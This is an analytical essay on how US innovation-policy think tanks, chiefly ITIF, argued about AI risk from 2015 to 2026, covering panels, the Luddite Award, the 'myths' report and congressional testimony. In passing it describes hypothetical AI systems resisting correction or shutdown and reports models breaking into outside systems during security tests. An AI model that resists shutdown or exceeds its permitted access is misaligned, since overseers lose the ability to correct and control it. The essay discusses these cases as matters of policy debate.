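# Innovation-Policy Think Tanks and the Debate over AI Risk, 2015 to 2026

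## The institutes, their vocabulary and the risks in dispute

Innovation-policy think tanks are research organisations that try to speed the development and use of new technology, usually by arguing for light regulation. Since 2015 a small group of them in the United States has argued that fear of artificial intelligence does more damage than most of the things people fear from it, because fear leads to hasty laws that delay useful inventions. Some of their opponents are civil-rights lawyers worried about biased hiring software. Others are philosophers and computer scientists who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and about existential risk, the possibility that such AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

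### Six institutes

Robert Atkinson founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington in 2006 and led it until May 2026, when Daniel Castro took over (ITIF, 2026). ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and its politics are harder to place than those of the other five. In its statement of principles, ITIF rejects both anti-corporate populism and doctrines that "romanticize free markets and limited government". It wants the state to support research and skills and to drive key industries, and one of its centers promotes what it calls "national developmentalism". Much of its AI work comes from the Center for Data Innovation, which it set up in July 2013 to promote policies that get the most out of data (ITIF, 2013). Castro ran the Center before becoming ITIF's president. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who had just retired from the Virginia House of Delegates, joined in June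 2026 as ITIF's associate director of AI policy.

The R Street Institute is younger and more plainly free-market. Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded it on June 1, 2012. *About R Street* describes its mission as support for "free markets and limited, effective government". Its main writer on AI is Adam Thierer. He joined in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center and had earlier worked at the Cato Institute, according to R Street's *Adam Thierer*.

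Mercatus, which leans pro-market, belongs to George Mason University in Virginia. Mercatus Center's *History and Timeline* traces it to 1980, when Richard Fink brought the Center for the Study of Market Processes to the university, and places its research in the tradition of economists such as F. A. Hayek and James Buchanan. Mercatus has had trouble keeping its AI specialists. Thierer went to R Street, Dean Ball went to the White House after holding other posts, and Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt* lists Mittelsteadt, a third AI specialist, as a former fellow.

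The Abundance Institute, in Salt Lake City, started in 2024. Its founder, Chris Koopman, had earlier helped launch a policy center at Utah State University. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of twelve that began by working on AI and energy. The institute is pro-market and unusually interested in changing the public mood as well as the law. Neil Chilson, a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, heads its AI policy work.

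The Cato Institute, which opened in 1977, is libertarian. The reference entry *Cato Institute* (2016) lists its principles as limited government, free markets, individual liberty and peace. Jennifer Huddleston, a former co-author of Thierer's, joined Cato to write on technology policy. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), founded in 1938, is the oldest of the six. It is centre-right, and closer to business conservatism than to Cato's libertarianism. Its writers on AI include James Pethokoukis, who covers technology and growth, and Brent Orrell, who studies work.

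The institutes disagree about a good deal. R Street teaches congressional staff about "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers", and a free-market critic would say that ITIF's industrial strategy asks government to do roughly that. Even when the two oppose the same AI bill, they may agree on little else in economic policy.

The institutes also share people, so when six of them take the same position, they have not made six independent judgements. The running bibliography that Thierer keeps includes a book from Cato, reports from Mercatus and AEI, a primer from the Abundance Institute, many articles written with Chilson, and a June 2023 event that R Street held with the Center for Data Innovation.

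### How a think tank reaches a legislator

Think tanks have no formal power, but their staff can read a bill closely and write about it faster than a legislator's office can. ITIF and R Street are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which allows only limited lobbying but is less restrictive about nonpartisan research and invited technical advice. This helps explain why so much of their work takes the form of studies and testimony.

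Thierer's bibliography shows how much one author produced in under ten weeks of 2025. On January 27, Thierer filed testimony in Virginia against a bill to regulate "high-risk" AI, followed on February 5 by testimony against a bill in Nebraska. On February 20, Thierer and an R Street colleague wrote to Virginia's governor opposing the Virginia bill, and on February 25 Thierer testified against a bill in Connecticut. In March, Thierer submitted comments to the federal government on its planned AI strategy and published a newspaper article against letting the states derail AI. On April 3, Thierer sent the federal government another filing, which proposed a pause on AI regulation.

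A report supplies arguments and sometimes a number that other people repeat. An event lets legislators' staff meet the authors. Testimony goes into the official record, and the witness may have to answer hostile questions. At a House subcommittee hearing in May 2025 on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", Thierer warned of a squeeze on American developers from both European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. A slogan like that is easy for a member to remember. But the majority party picks most of the witnesses at congressional hearings, so an invitation is better evidence that a chairman already liked the argument than that the argument changed anyone's mind.

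Comments to agencies get less attention but may matter more. When the Trump administration asked for public comment on what its AI Action Plan should contain, Chilson and Smith (2025) responded for the Abundance Institute in *Comment on Request for Information*. Their filing includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution", so an institute's ideas could enter federal policy without credit. Model bills are another route into law. An outside group drafts the text, and a legislator in any state can introduce it with small changes. The best-known distributor of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network of state legislators and businesses.

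Think tanks also reach policymakers through personal contact. An R Street job advertisement for a technology policy director mentions "consulting with a congressional staffer about the technology elements of a proposed bill" as part of a typical day. In the summer of 2026 the institute also offered House and Senate policy staff a six-week evening course. According to R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, each Thursday session started with drinks, followed by an off-the-record discussion of regulation, cybersecurity, elections, energy or health through "a market-oriented lens". Staff are a sensible group to teach because they write the memos that members read before a vote, but outsiders cannot check what the teaching changed.

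The most direct route is to take a government job. Dean Ball was a fellow at Mercatus, which has received millions of dollars from a Koch family foundation, before he advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) quotes a description of Ball as "intimately involved in the drafting" of the AI Action Plan. Ball then joined another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. Its *Updates from the AI Team* later announced his move to OpenAI. Maldonado moved in the other direction, from a legislature to ITIF.

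### Five kinds of risk

People who say they worry about AI may mean any of several things.

Job loss means machines take over paid work faster than the people who did it can find other work. Bias means a system treats some groups worse than others, for example when it sorts job applications or prices loans. Privacy harm covers both the collection of personal data and what software infers from it, such as an illness inferred from shopping habits. Misuse means a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, through fraud, a cyberattack or help with a weapon. Loss of control means an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. Human extinction is the extreme case of loss of control, though misuse involving a biological weapon could in principle cause it too.

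These risks differ in ways that matter for law. An auditor can test for bias today by comparing a system's decisions across groups, and a bank can withdraw a bad model and compensate the people it turned down. Economists can count lost jobs, though they disagree about the cause. A permanent loss of control could not be corrected, and the worst case can never appear in past data because nobody would be left to record it. Researchers can study small failures of control, but the two sides dispute how far these predict a large one. The risks also need different remedies, such as retraining programmes for people who lose their jobs and an emergency shutdown switch for a rogue system.

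Yet the institutes have often responded to all these risks together. The Abundance Institute's mission statement opens with "Fear is costing us our future", a line that covers AI, energy and any other new technology. The University of Utah's profile of the institute supports this idea with examples of past scares, including claims that bicycle riding caused appendicitis and that the radio would soften the brain.

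There is a decent argument for treating the risks together. If the public and the press habitually overreact, they should do so whatever the technology, and a long record of false alarms is a reason to discount the next one. Legislators also often put several risks in one bill. But the record needs to include the alarms that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, to show how often alarm is mistaken. Even a fair count would give only a starting estimate, because whether engineers can control a particular AI system depends on the system, and past alarm about bicycles is little evidence of that.

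ITIF has at times been more careful. The summary of a report featured on ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page says that some concerns about AI are legitimate and others are not, that many need no immediate regulation, and that only a few need rules written for AI specifically. This is a better way to argue because critics can address each concern separately. The Center's writers were still making such distinctions in September 2026. One post summarised on ITIF's *Data Innovation* page granted that AI presents "real risks" deserving serious investment in testing and monitoring, but denied that claims of an imminent existential threat had a clear empirical basis. Another, on rogue AI, seemed to treat loss of control as a serious engineering problem, favouring safeguards that make dangerous behaviour easier to detect and faster to contain.

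### Framing, and three terms of the debate

Framing an issue means presenting it so that one definition of the problem, one cause and one remedy seem natural. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in 1993, which also includes a moral judgement. Asking about evidence instead is more useful for judging policy arguments, so the four questions for each case below are what problem the speaker names, who or what supposedly causes it, what remedy follows, and what evidence the speaker offers.

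In the Abundance Institute's mission statement, the problem is that society holds back technology before it can improve lives, and the cause is a mix of "cultural anxieties and policy challenges". The remedy is to change the public story and shape policy before a technology goes mainstream. The statement contains no evidence, though the institute's longer papers try to supply some. For someone who fears superintelligence, the problem is a machine with the wrong goals, and the cause is developers who build it before they can control it. The remedy is safety research or a legal limit, and the evidence is mostly reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Both framings leave something out, but a framing can still be accurate, so identifying one does not refute it.

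The precautionary principle and permissionless innovation come up constantly in this debate. The precautionary principle, in its strong form, requires those who propose a possibly harmful technology to show that it is safe before anyone may use it. Weaker versions only permit government to act before harm is proven. Permissionless innovation is Thierer's term for the opposite default, under which people may try new technology without prior approval and society deals with any harms afterwards. The choice between them is largely about who carries the burden of proof, and it matters most when harms are irreversible.

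A techno-panic is an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, out of proportion to its dangers. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) leaves out the disproportion, defining the term as "intense public, political, and academic responses" when a medium or technology appears or people adopt it. Under that definition, even a fully justified alarm would count as a panic. Anyone who uses the term as a criticism therefore has to show separately that the reaction is disproportionate, which requires some estimate of the danger.

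### The debate in early 2015

The AI of 2015 could label photographs and play simple video games. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk into the newspapers. Its central argument has two premises. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, improve its abilities and gather resources. Together, they imply that a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would have reasons to resist correction and take what people need, even if it did not hate people.

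How fast this could happen was a separate matter. Bostrom treated the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine does most of its own research, each gain in ability increases optimization power. Growth then speeds up unless the problems get harder just as quickly.

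Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, collected the better objections in a sympathetic review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation too widely spread for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress, which weakens the top half of the fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who later became a prominent voice for caution, suggested that machines might hit a "wall" of complexity that also limits human minds. All three objections concern the speed and scale of the change, and none shows that a powerful machine would have safe goals.

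Much of the press criticism was weaker. Brundage complained that many articles tried to debunk the worry by pointing to the limits of existing AI. But Bostrom had said that the machines he worried about might be decades away, and that the safety problem was hard enough to justify starting work on it early.

Famous people had meanwhile drawn much more attention to the warning. Elon Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not.

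That same month the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed. In this mild document, the signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying research agenda covered unemployment, privacy and the law on self-driving cars as well as the control of very capable machines, so the institutes were not alone in lumping the risks together. Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which, by Brundage's account, $1.5 million was to go toward a center that Bostrom led.

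In early 2015, the institutes thus had very little actual regulation of superintelligence to oppose. Brundage himself faulted the book for having few concrete proposals. But Thierer, still at Mercatus, had already applied the case against precaution to robots. In a September 2014 essay listed in the bibliography, he attacked the idea of a federal robotics commission.

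## The 2015 panel, the Luddite Award and the 2016 report on AI myths

In 2015 there was almost no regulation of superintelligence for ITIF to oppose, so it criticised the public discussion of it. That summer it held a public panel on whether intelligent computers threaten humanity. In January 2016 it gave a mock prize, the Luddite Award, to people who had said computers might, and in June it published a report that classed the threat as a myth. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president at the time, was central to all three. He continued to support research into AI safety, but he became much ruder about the people who thought the danger serious.

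### The panel of June 30, 2015

In ITIF's invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, the organisers listed three films from that year with digital villains and asked whether the sky was really falling. The panel was less slanted than the invitation. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute and held one of its grants. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University also had a grant from the institute. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. The other panellists were Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and Atkinson.

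According to ITIF's write-up of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Russell expected it to be hard to build human values into a machine, partly because people do not agree on those values. InsideSources reported that he also said a machine able to make its own decisions could be dangerous if it worked out how to avoid being turned off. He said that whether AI became a threat depended on what people did beforehand, and he compared it with climate change and nuclear weapons, where the damage can pass a point of no return.

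FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that Soares complained that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, but very little time went into making it conform to human goals. He added that he was not calling for work on AI to stop.

Arkin was most critical of his own profession. "We are an arrogant crew," he said, and he did not want policymakers to leave safety to AI researchers or roboticists. As a modest remedy, he proposed that applicants for National Science Foundation grants explain the social implications of their work, without an ethics panel reviewing their answers.

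Veloso doubted the premise. She said computers could be very good at one task, such as chess, but she did not foresee anyone combining language, planning and other abilities in one machine. She also said that every technology carries some danger, even a hair dryer. She still wanted more funding for research on building protections into future AI.

Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way, but he objected to "doomsday scenarios". He thought they could cut off research funding or start a backlash that halted progress on a technology able to relieve problems as large as world hunger. FedScoop also reported that he accused some panelists of advocating Luddism.

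The panelists' guesses for when superhuman machine intelligence would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years away. This made little difference to their recommendations, because some safety research is cheap enough to be worth doing in either case. Atkinson differed from Russell and Soares mainly over how to talk about the danger in public. His case rested on the testable prediction that frightening talk would lead to less money for AI.

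On July 15 Atkinson appeared at another ITIF event, this time opposite Wendell Wallach, who had just published a book on the dangers of new technology. The announcement grouped together lost jobs, depressed wages, inequality, the end of privacy and "a potentially mortal threat to mankind". A year later, the myths report grouped its subjects in much the same way.

### The Luddite Award

ITIF named its annual award for the year's worst obstruction of technology after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF says the public gave the first award, for 2014, to the states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars within their borders. ITIF therefore sided with Musk, who runs Tesla, in the award's first year.

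On December 21, 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees for the second award. They included "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking as the examples. The others included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, and Wyoming for outlawing citizen science.

In the report on the nominees, ITIF wrote that neo-Luddites had exchanged their sledgehammers for "bad ideas" and were trying to convince the public that innovation causes social problems and should therefore be thwarted. In an earlier paper on robots and jobs, ITIF (2013) had applied "neo-Luddite" to the view that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment. But Musk and Hawking fit ITIF's definition badly. Hawking's argument, which IBTimes UK (2015) quoted beside the nomination, was that humans evolve slowly and could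 not compete with a machine that redesigned itself. A person can make that forecast and still want AI research to continue.

Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quoted ITIF's reasoning at length. ITIF argued that anyone who said systems like IBM's Watson or a learning thermostat would be smart enough to take over the world misunderstood AI. It said full autonomy, if it ever came, was "more like a century than a decade" away. ITIF thought this "should not be debatable", although Atkinson had sat on a panel six months earlier where the estimates started at five years.

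ITIF also misdescribed Bostrom in the nomination, presenting him as arguing that superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". His argument is about machines with carelessly chosen goals, and it doesn't assume that they would want to do either. In another passage, which Gizmodo Australia quoted, ITIF warned that the campaign against AI might end all research funding except for work on "how to control, rather than enable AI". In June, Atkinson had said that this kind of work should already be happening.

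Russell and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, replied within three days. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also thought superhuman machines could cause trouble, and argued that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to those two. This argument relies on the two men's reputations, and great engineers can be wrong about the future.

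Their other arguments were better. Hard research questions may take decades to answer, so a distant danger can still justify starting now. They also argued that safety research protects the field's funding, because a visible failure, like the "Flash Crash" on the stock market, could destroy public confidence in AI. Funding had in fact risen as the debate intensified. After Musk's gift for safety research, the Leverhulme Foundation had put in $15 million, and the newly founded OpenAI had announced a billion dollars. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but there was no sign that funds were drying up, as Atkinson had warned they would, and investment kept growing over the following decade.

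ITIF announced in January 2016 that the alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27 percent of a month-long public vote. It did not say how many people voted, and people who answer a think tank's online poll about Luddites are unlikely to represent the general public.

"Do we think either of them personally are Luddites?" Atkinson asked of Musk and Hawking in the announcement. "No, of course not." He called them pioneers and said that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did, including research to make it safe. His complaint was that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood by demonising AI in the popular imagination, as when Musk spoke of "summoning the demon". This is more reasonable than the name of the prize suggests, since headlines can exaggerate a careful warning and Musk himself chose the word "demon".

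The prize also led to some careless headlines. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, tied the prize largely to an open letter against autonomous weapons, which had been the subject of a separate nomination. The mistake was easy to make because ITIF had named Hawking in both nominations.

Critics mostly attacked the label. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, compared ITIF's award with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out from 1975 to 1988 to shame wasteful government spending. Proxmire often picked on publicly funded research, and people who cared about science complained that the fear of ridicule discouraged risky work. ITIF, an institute devoted to innovation, had adopted the same device. The article agreed with ITIF that some alarms, such as those over vaccines and genetically modified food,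 were unsubstantiated or bogus, but argued that the honest response was to show where they went wrong. It also defended the original Luddites, who had good reason to fear for their livelihoods. A weaker suggestion, offered only as a "perhaps", was that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that fund it.

In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack worried that the belligerence of American politics was spreading to scientific debate. She offered nuclear power as a counterexample, because doubts about it had helped innovation in another field by keeping research on renewable energy alive. A criticism in Inverse may be harder for ITIF to dismiss, because its writer thought an AI apocalypse was far off and disliked the open letters for feeding public fear. The writer still thought that calling people Luddites got in the way of a discussion worth having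 early.

### Five fears in one report

Atkinson published *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (2016) five months after the Luddite Award. On its page for the report, ITIF argued that slower AI development would mean lower income growth and slower progress in health care and the environment. In the executive summary, Atkinson responds to five fears one by one.

| The "myth" | ITIF's "reality" | Main reason |
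|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy most jobs | Modestly higher productivity, no effect on total jobs or unemployment | AI is narrow, and the savings from automation return as spending that creates other work |
| AI will make us stupid | AI will help people make smarter decisions | Some skills will fade, as horse riding did, but the machines will make fewer errors or nobody will use them |
| AI will destroy our privacy | No effect on privacy | Existing rules cover the data, and Congress can forbid its collection |
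| AI will enable bias and abuse | In most cases less bias than humans show | Biased results come from human instructions or data, and human decisions are usually worse |
| Smart machines may exterminate the human race | "We will be lucky" if they can make a sandwich | Progress is slow, machines differ from minds, and people would not build unsafe ones |

Atkinson also wrote a popular version for HuffPost, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*. He timed it for a White House discussion of AI, in the same year that the White House's science and technology council, NSTC, produced its own report on AI. In the article he named as opponents Cathy O'Neil, who was writing about biased algorithms, and Bostrom, who was writing about machines that nobody had built. These concerns were different enough that a reader could easily accept either one and reject the other.

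Of the concerns the report calls myths, bias is the most clearly mislabeled, because an auditor can measure it. Atkinson conceded that algorithms can produce discriminatory outcomes when they learn from data that reflects bias, which is a large part of what the critics were saying. He replied by comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, but the result of that comparison will differ from one system to the next. The privacy heading also makes a stronger claim ("no effect") than the text, which describes the threat as "little greater" than with other software.

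On jobs, the grouping works the other way, because this is the best argument of the five and it lends the rest some authority. Atkinson's fullest version came two years later. Atkinson (2018), in *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, took up a well-known Oxford estimate that automation could eliminate 47 percent of US jobs in 20 years. Suppose that rising productivity removes 3.1 percent of the remaining jobs every year and that nobody who loses one finds another. The share left after 20 years is

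0.969²⁰ ≈ 0.53

which is the 47 percent loss. But American productivity grew faster than 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s, Atkinson said, and unemployment was very low. Cheaper production left people with money to spend, and what they spent it on employed the workers whom machines had displaced. So even a frightening number of lost jobs can be compatible with full employment.

Atkinson mentioned in passing that the extra spending creates jobs "unless" AI can do the new work as well. In the 1960s no machine could. The answers on jobs and extinction therefore both depend on AI remaining narrow, meaning good at one kind of task and useless at others.

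The fear of extinction is weakened most by the list format because it comes fifth. Readers who have just seen four worries answered with history and existing law are ready to treat the last as more of the same. Atkinson also applied the same remedy to it. He wanted governments to address risks "if and when they arise", under what ITIF calls the innovation principle, a presumption that new technology is good. That approach suits a biased lending model much better than an irreversible loss of control.

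The Future of Life Institute, on the other side of the debate, also published a list of myths. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* treats some questions as real controversies among leading experts, including AI's effect on jobs and whether or when human-level AI will arrive. ITIF had listed much the same questions as myths.

### Shovels, tractors and the fifth myth

Atkinson's case against the extinction fear comes down to four claims:

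1. AI systems are tools, "no different than shovels or tractors".
2. Progress is slower than people think, because chips are no longer speeding up as they did and AI has advanced only modestly outside deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data.
3. Machines and human minds are completely different systems, so even major advances are unlikely to give a machine human intellect, imagination or adaptability.
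4. If people did manage to build human-level machines, the machines would stay under human control, because nobody would build them unless they were largely safe.

The tool comparison is partly right. A shovel has no purposes, so when it does harm, a person is to blame, and existing law can deal with that person. This is why Atkinson wanted rules for lending and health care but none for AI as such. The idea still has academic defenders, including Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech. According to The University Network's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he argues that doomsday scenarios rest on misunderstandings of both how AI works and how societies shape technology, and he favours targeted rules for particular systems.

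Unlike a shovel, the machine that Russell described to the ITIF panel would choose its own way to reach the goal its user gave it, which might include keeping itself switched on. Atkinson could reply that the user still set the goal. That may be enough to decide who pays the damages, but it does not help anyone stop the machine. Few commercial systems in 2016 chose their own steps over any length of time, so the comparison with a shovel was more accurate then than after companies began selling AI agents.

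The claim about slow progress excluded deep learning, which produced most of the later gains. Other areas of AI may well have been advancing slowly, but that did not matter much. In 2018 Atkinson answered people who expected developers to get round slower chips by using many at once. He said McDonald's was not going to put a multi-million-dollar supercomputer in every restaurant. It did not have to, because developers run large models in data centres and sell access over the internet, so thousands of customers share the cost of the machine.

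Machines do differ from minds, but this proves little, since aeroplanes differ from birds and still fly. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist whom Atkinson quoted, made the point better. He argued that when a person does something well, we assume that the person can do related things too, and we wrongly extend this assumption to machines. This was a good warning about the AI of 2016, and it is still useful because a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at a neighbouring one. It is a reason to test what a machine can do, but it doesn't establish a limit on what later machines will be able to do.

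The claim about control matters most, because it is meant to hold even if the other three fail, but it is also the weakest. Atkinson used the same reasoning when he wrote that AI would make fewer errors than people, since otherwise nobody would use it. Both arguments depend on the market weeding out bad technology. Markets do this fairly well when the buyer suffers from the defect and notices it in time, but badly when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did with leaded petrol. They would also do it badly in the case Bostrom worried about, a machine that looks safe to its builders until it is too late to change it.

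A more charitable reading is that Atkinson meant engineers would take care to make such machines safe before building them. Russell also hoped they would, and said that whether AI became a threat depended on it. But the people asking for that care are part of the reason to expect it, so it makes little sense to give them a Luddite Award. Atkinson's own report also recommended more money for research on making AI safer, more secure and more transparent.

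### How the claims stood in December 2026

The forecast on jobs has held so far. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is a small number in a labour force of about 170 million, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

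Some of the details have held up less well. In 2018 Atkinson cited laying a carpet and designing a marketing campaign as human tasks too complex for AI to take over easily. AI poses little threat to carpet layers yet, but Goldman now sees it weighing on employment in marketing and graphic design. The Oxford estimate that Atkinson attacked covers the 20 years from 2013, so a sharp fall in employment before 2033 would still vindicate it. He has not changed his mind. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Atkinson (2026) answered a prediction of heavy job losses with "Won't happen" and listed game wardens, priests, plumbers and flight attendants among those AI will not replace.

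Nobody can yet judge the claim about extinction, because both sides expected humanity to be alive in 2026. The supporting claims are easier to check, and they have weakened a great deal. In 2018 Atkinson said the chance of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human ability, within the next century was about the same as that of an asteroid destroying the earth. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI's AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Those agents are far more capable than a narrow tool that recognises cats, though they are not AGI.

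The prediction "more like a century than a decade" was literally right about the decade, which ended without superintelligence, but a century now looks much less likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who is sceptical of very fast change, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Atkinson still sees no reason to expect AGI "anytime soon, if ever", and points out that AI cannot look after toddlers in a daycare centre. That is true, but a system could be dangerous without that ability.

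As for the assurance that people would build only largely safe machines, developers have kept releasing more capable systems while their methods of control remain imperfect. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. None of this was a catastrophe, and "largely safe" is vague enough that Atkinson could say these systems qualify. Still, these events suggest that builders can be wrong about what their machines will do.

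### From the report to the witness table

Testimony continued to draw on the report long after its publication. On December 12, 2017, a subcommittee of the US Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on machine learning and AI. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), confirms the date. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the hearing, according to the Benton Institute's *Digital Decision-Making* (2017). ITIF's witness was Daniel Castro, then its vice president.

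In *Digital Decision-Making*, Castro (2017) twice cited the myths report, itself an argument, as a source for what he told senators. One note supports his statement that fears of mass unemployment and human extinction come from the notion that AGI is "feasible, imminent, and uncontrollable". He said such systems would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future. In the other note, he cited the report as a thorough rebuttal of fears about jobs.

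Castro was calmer than Atkinson. He granted that some workers would lose their jobs and asked for a strong safety net and retraining. He also made an economic argument about bias that is not in the report's summary. If one lender's software wrongly turned down creditworthy members of a minority, a competitor could profit by lending to them. This works only if competitors can see the mistake and do not use similar software. His main theme was China. He said American debates dwelt too much on displaced workers and biased algorithms and ignored the more pressing danger of losing economic and military leadership. In the 2016 summary, the harm from fear was slower growth and slower progress in areas such as health care. To the Senate, he added the risk of falling behind a rival, which gave members who cared little about productivity a reason to listen.

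Atkinson testified in Sacramento on January 25, 2018, before the Little Hoover Commission, an independent California state body that studies how the government can work better. He cited the myths report in the second paragraph of his testimony. He said the United States was in the "Rising Panic" phase of a techno-panic cycle, which ITIF had first described for privacy fears. He also said some claims about AI were so comical that he was surprised anyone took them seriously.

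He advised California to use AI in its own agencies, reject a universal basic income, and tell unemployed workers plainly that they could keep their benefits while they trained for a new occupation. He cited a study in which displaced workers who received information about training were 40 percent more likely to enrol. He argued that any regulatory framework should be federal because AI crosses state borders, and that "we shouldn't regulate AI itself." In most cases, he said, rules should cover the uses of AI, such as credit reporting, whatever kind of computer system a firm has.

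The commission issued its report, *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California*, that November. Its chair, Pedro Nava, complained that California was not truly engaged in the race to harness AI, a criticism Atkinson would have welcomed. But Nava also said that AI could affect 1 to 11 million jobs in the state by 2030 (YubaNet, 2018). The upper figure was more than half of the state's jobs, so Atkinson had evidently not persuaded Nava to dismiss large estimates. The commission could also have wanted more AI without ITIF's influence.

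In October 2018, Atkinson republished the report as a 50-page article in an Indian computer science journal, titled *"It Is Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2018). On November 1, 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Atkinson briefed a US Senate forum on AI and employment under the heading "Dystopian Job Predictions Are Wrong" (Atkinson, 2023).

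## The 2019 report against the precautionary principle

In the 2016 myths report, Robert Atkinson answered fears about AI one at a time. Three years later, his ITIF colleagues Castro and McLaughlin (2019) attacked the precautionary principle, which they believed was turning such fears into law. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that governments should stop making developers prove AI safe in advance and should deal with specific problems if they occur. Most of their examples are everyday technologies, such as delivery robots and doorbells that recognise faces, but they also made a short concession about nuclear power that is very important to the argument over superintelligence.

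### The two principles

Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle in its strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a technology. Their alternative, the innovation principle, rests on the claim that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks". If that is true, competition, lawsuits and existing laws can usually handle any problems. Under this principle, government should add a rule only where it has reason to expect those forces to fail and the possible harm is more than minor, and it should design the rule to burden innovators as little as possible.

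The report leaves more room for regulation than its title suggests. Castro and McLaughlin think it "completely legitimate" to regulate the safety of self-driving cars. They also propose "algorithmic accountability," which would require companies to check that the algorithms they use work as intended and to correct harmful results, such as a wrongly refused loan. Penalties would rise with the company's negligence and the severity of the harm.

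The report's comparison of the two principles is a little unfair, though. Its innovation principle has an exception for serious harms, while its precautionary principle has none for trivial harms, and most rules would look sensible next to one that strict.

### Eleven policies and ten harms

The report lists eleven policies, some of them already law in 2019 and others only proposals, in three classes.

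| How the policy treats AI | Policies criticised |
|---|---|
| Too dangerous to allow | Bans on lethal autonomous weapons, government use of facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and delivery robots |
| Too dangerous unless proven safe | A federal safety board for algorithms, permits to slow the arrival of self-driving trucks, special waivers for many drone flights |
| Too dangerous without strict rules | Express consent for scans of faces or fingerprints, restrictive rules for testing self-driving cars, a duty to explain algorithmic decisions, a right to human review |

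Some of the report's examples are easy to criticize. A New York taxi group wanted a 50-year ban on self-driving cars because it feared for drivers' jobs. New York State made companies test such cars under police supervision and pay for the escort, and very little testing took place there. In Illinois, a mother sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her son's thumbprint for a season pass. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that people suing under its biometric privacy law did not have to show actual harm, which exposed the company to damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

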